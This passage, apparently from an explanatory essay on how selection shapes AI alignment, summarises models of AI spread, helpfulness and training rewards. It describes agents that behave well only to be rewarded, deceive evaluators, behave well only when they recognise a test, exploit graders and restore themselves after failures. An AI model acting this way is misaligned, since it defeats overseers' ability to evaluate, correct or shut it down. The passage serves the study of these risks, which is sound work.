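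The model also leaves out internal goals and beliefs about the world. It tracks only behavior, so a copy that cares about the rule and one that follows it to get copied are equally successful. It assumes that evaluators can tell which action deserves a reward and that agents can't manipulate them. If people reward rule-breaking because they notice only the finished work, agents learn to break rules through socialization. The model therefore shows how selection could make conduct match what people reward, which is a weaker result than producing agents that want what people intend.

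### When helping people helps an AI spread

A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), examines whether selection would favour AI systems that spend some of their own resources on helping people. Helping makes people better off, but if every system shares the benefits of a richer human population, those that do not help will spread faster, so the helpful systems need an advantage that the others do not get.

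Lo and Zhao find a possible advantage for helpful systems in shared failures. Copies of a system depend on the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all, and people may choose to restore those that have been helpful. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each helpful copy leaves 1.5 copies and each selfish one leaves 2 in nine periods out of ten. In the remaining period, a fault disables every copy, and people restore 80% of the helpful ones but only 10% of the selfish ones.

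| Copies that are helpful | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|
| None | × 1.48 |
| 27% (best) | × 1.55 |
| 50% | × 1.53 |
| All | × 1.41 |

Selection favours some helpfulness here even though helpfulness slows growth in normal times. The advantage disappears once more than about 25% of the selfish copies recover, whether because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that, for selection to favour helpfulness, people must be accurate enough in choosing which AI systems to restore, and the systems must remain dependent enough on people to restore them.

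Selection can weaken both conditions. AI systems that invest in their own recovery may spread, and people who do not evaluate systems still benefit when others do. Some helpfulness is not always enough either. Lo and Zhao find conditions in which selection keeps a partly helpful AI population while the human population declines. Their equations for human population growth are a rough assumption, so the result shows that this is possible but not how likely it is.

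In one model, penalties for bad conduct spread real compliance only when they are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that evading or deceiving the evaluators becomes more worthwhile. Good conduct that depends on restrictions also fades after they are lifted, unless something else continues to reward it.

### What developers could change

Developers control rewards, the variety of training tasks and the training data. These affect the odds of alignment in different ways.

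Rewards determine which agents survive selection. On Bostrom's view, rewarding capability alone does little for alignment, because agents with almost any final goal will learn the same useful skills. The rewards must also depend on conduct. Brennan and colleagues argue that developers must also keep rewarding conduct in every later stage of training, or stop task-only training from changing the model. They recommend a fixed prohibition on an action when designers are sure that people would never want it. But if the designers are wrong and people reward the action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition survives an average of only 20 encounters in their model. On Land's view, rewards chosen before release would matter less as competition continued, so limiting the competition would matter more.

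Training on more varied tasks should make an agent's beliefs more accurate, but it makes alignment more likely only if the tasks distinguish aligned goals from misaligned ones, as randomly placing the coin did in CoinRun. In the earlier example with 100 revealing situations, doubling their number would reduce the share of ordinary misaligned agents that survive selection from 0.6% to less than 0.01%. But it would not remove any misaligned agents that understand the grader and always behave well in training. To remove those, developers would need situations that the agents don't recognise as tests.

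Training data can change the odds that an AI is aligned before reward-based selection begins, as documents about well-behaved AI did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. If such documents raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, and rewards then kept ten times as large a share of aligned agents as of misaligned ones, the final odds would be 10:3 instead of 10:9. Data can also influence what the rewards select for. Inoculation prompting does this by telling a model that an exploit is allowed. This influence could also be harmful, since documents that explain how graders work may help a misaligned model earn high scores without changing its goals.
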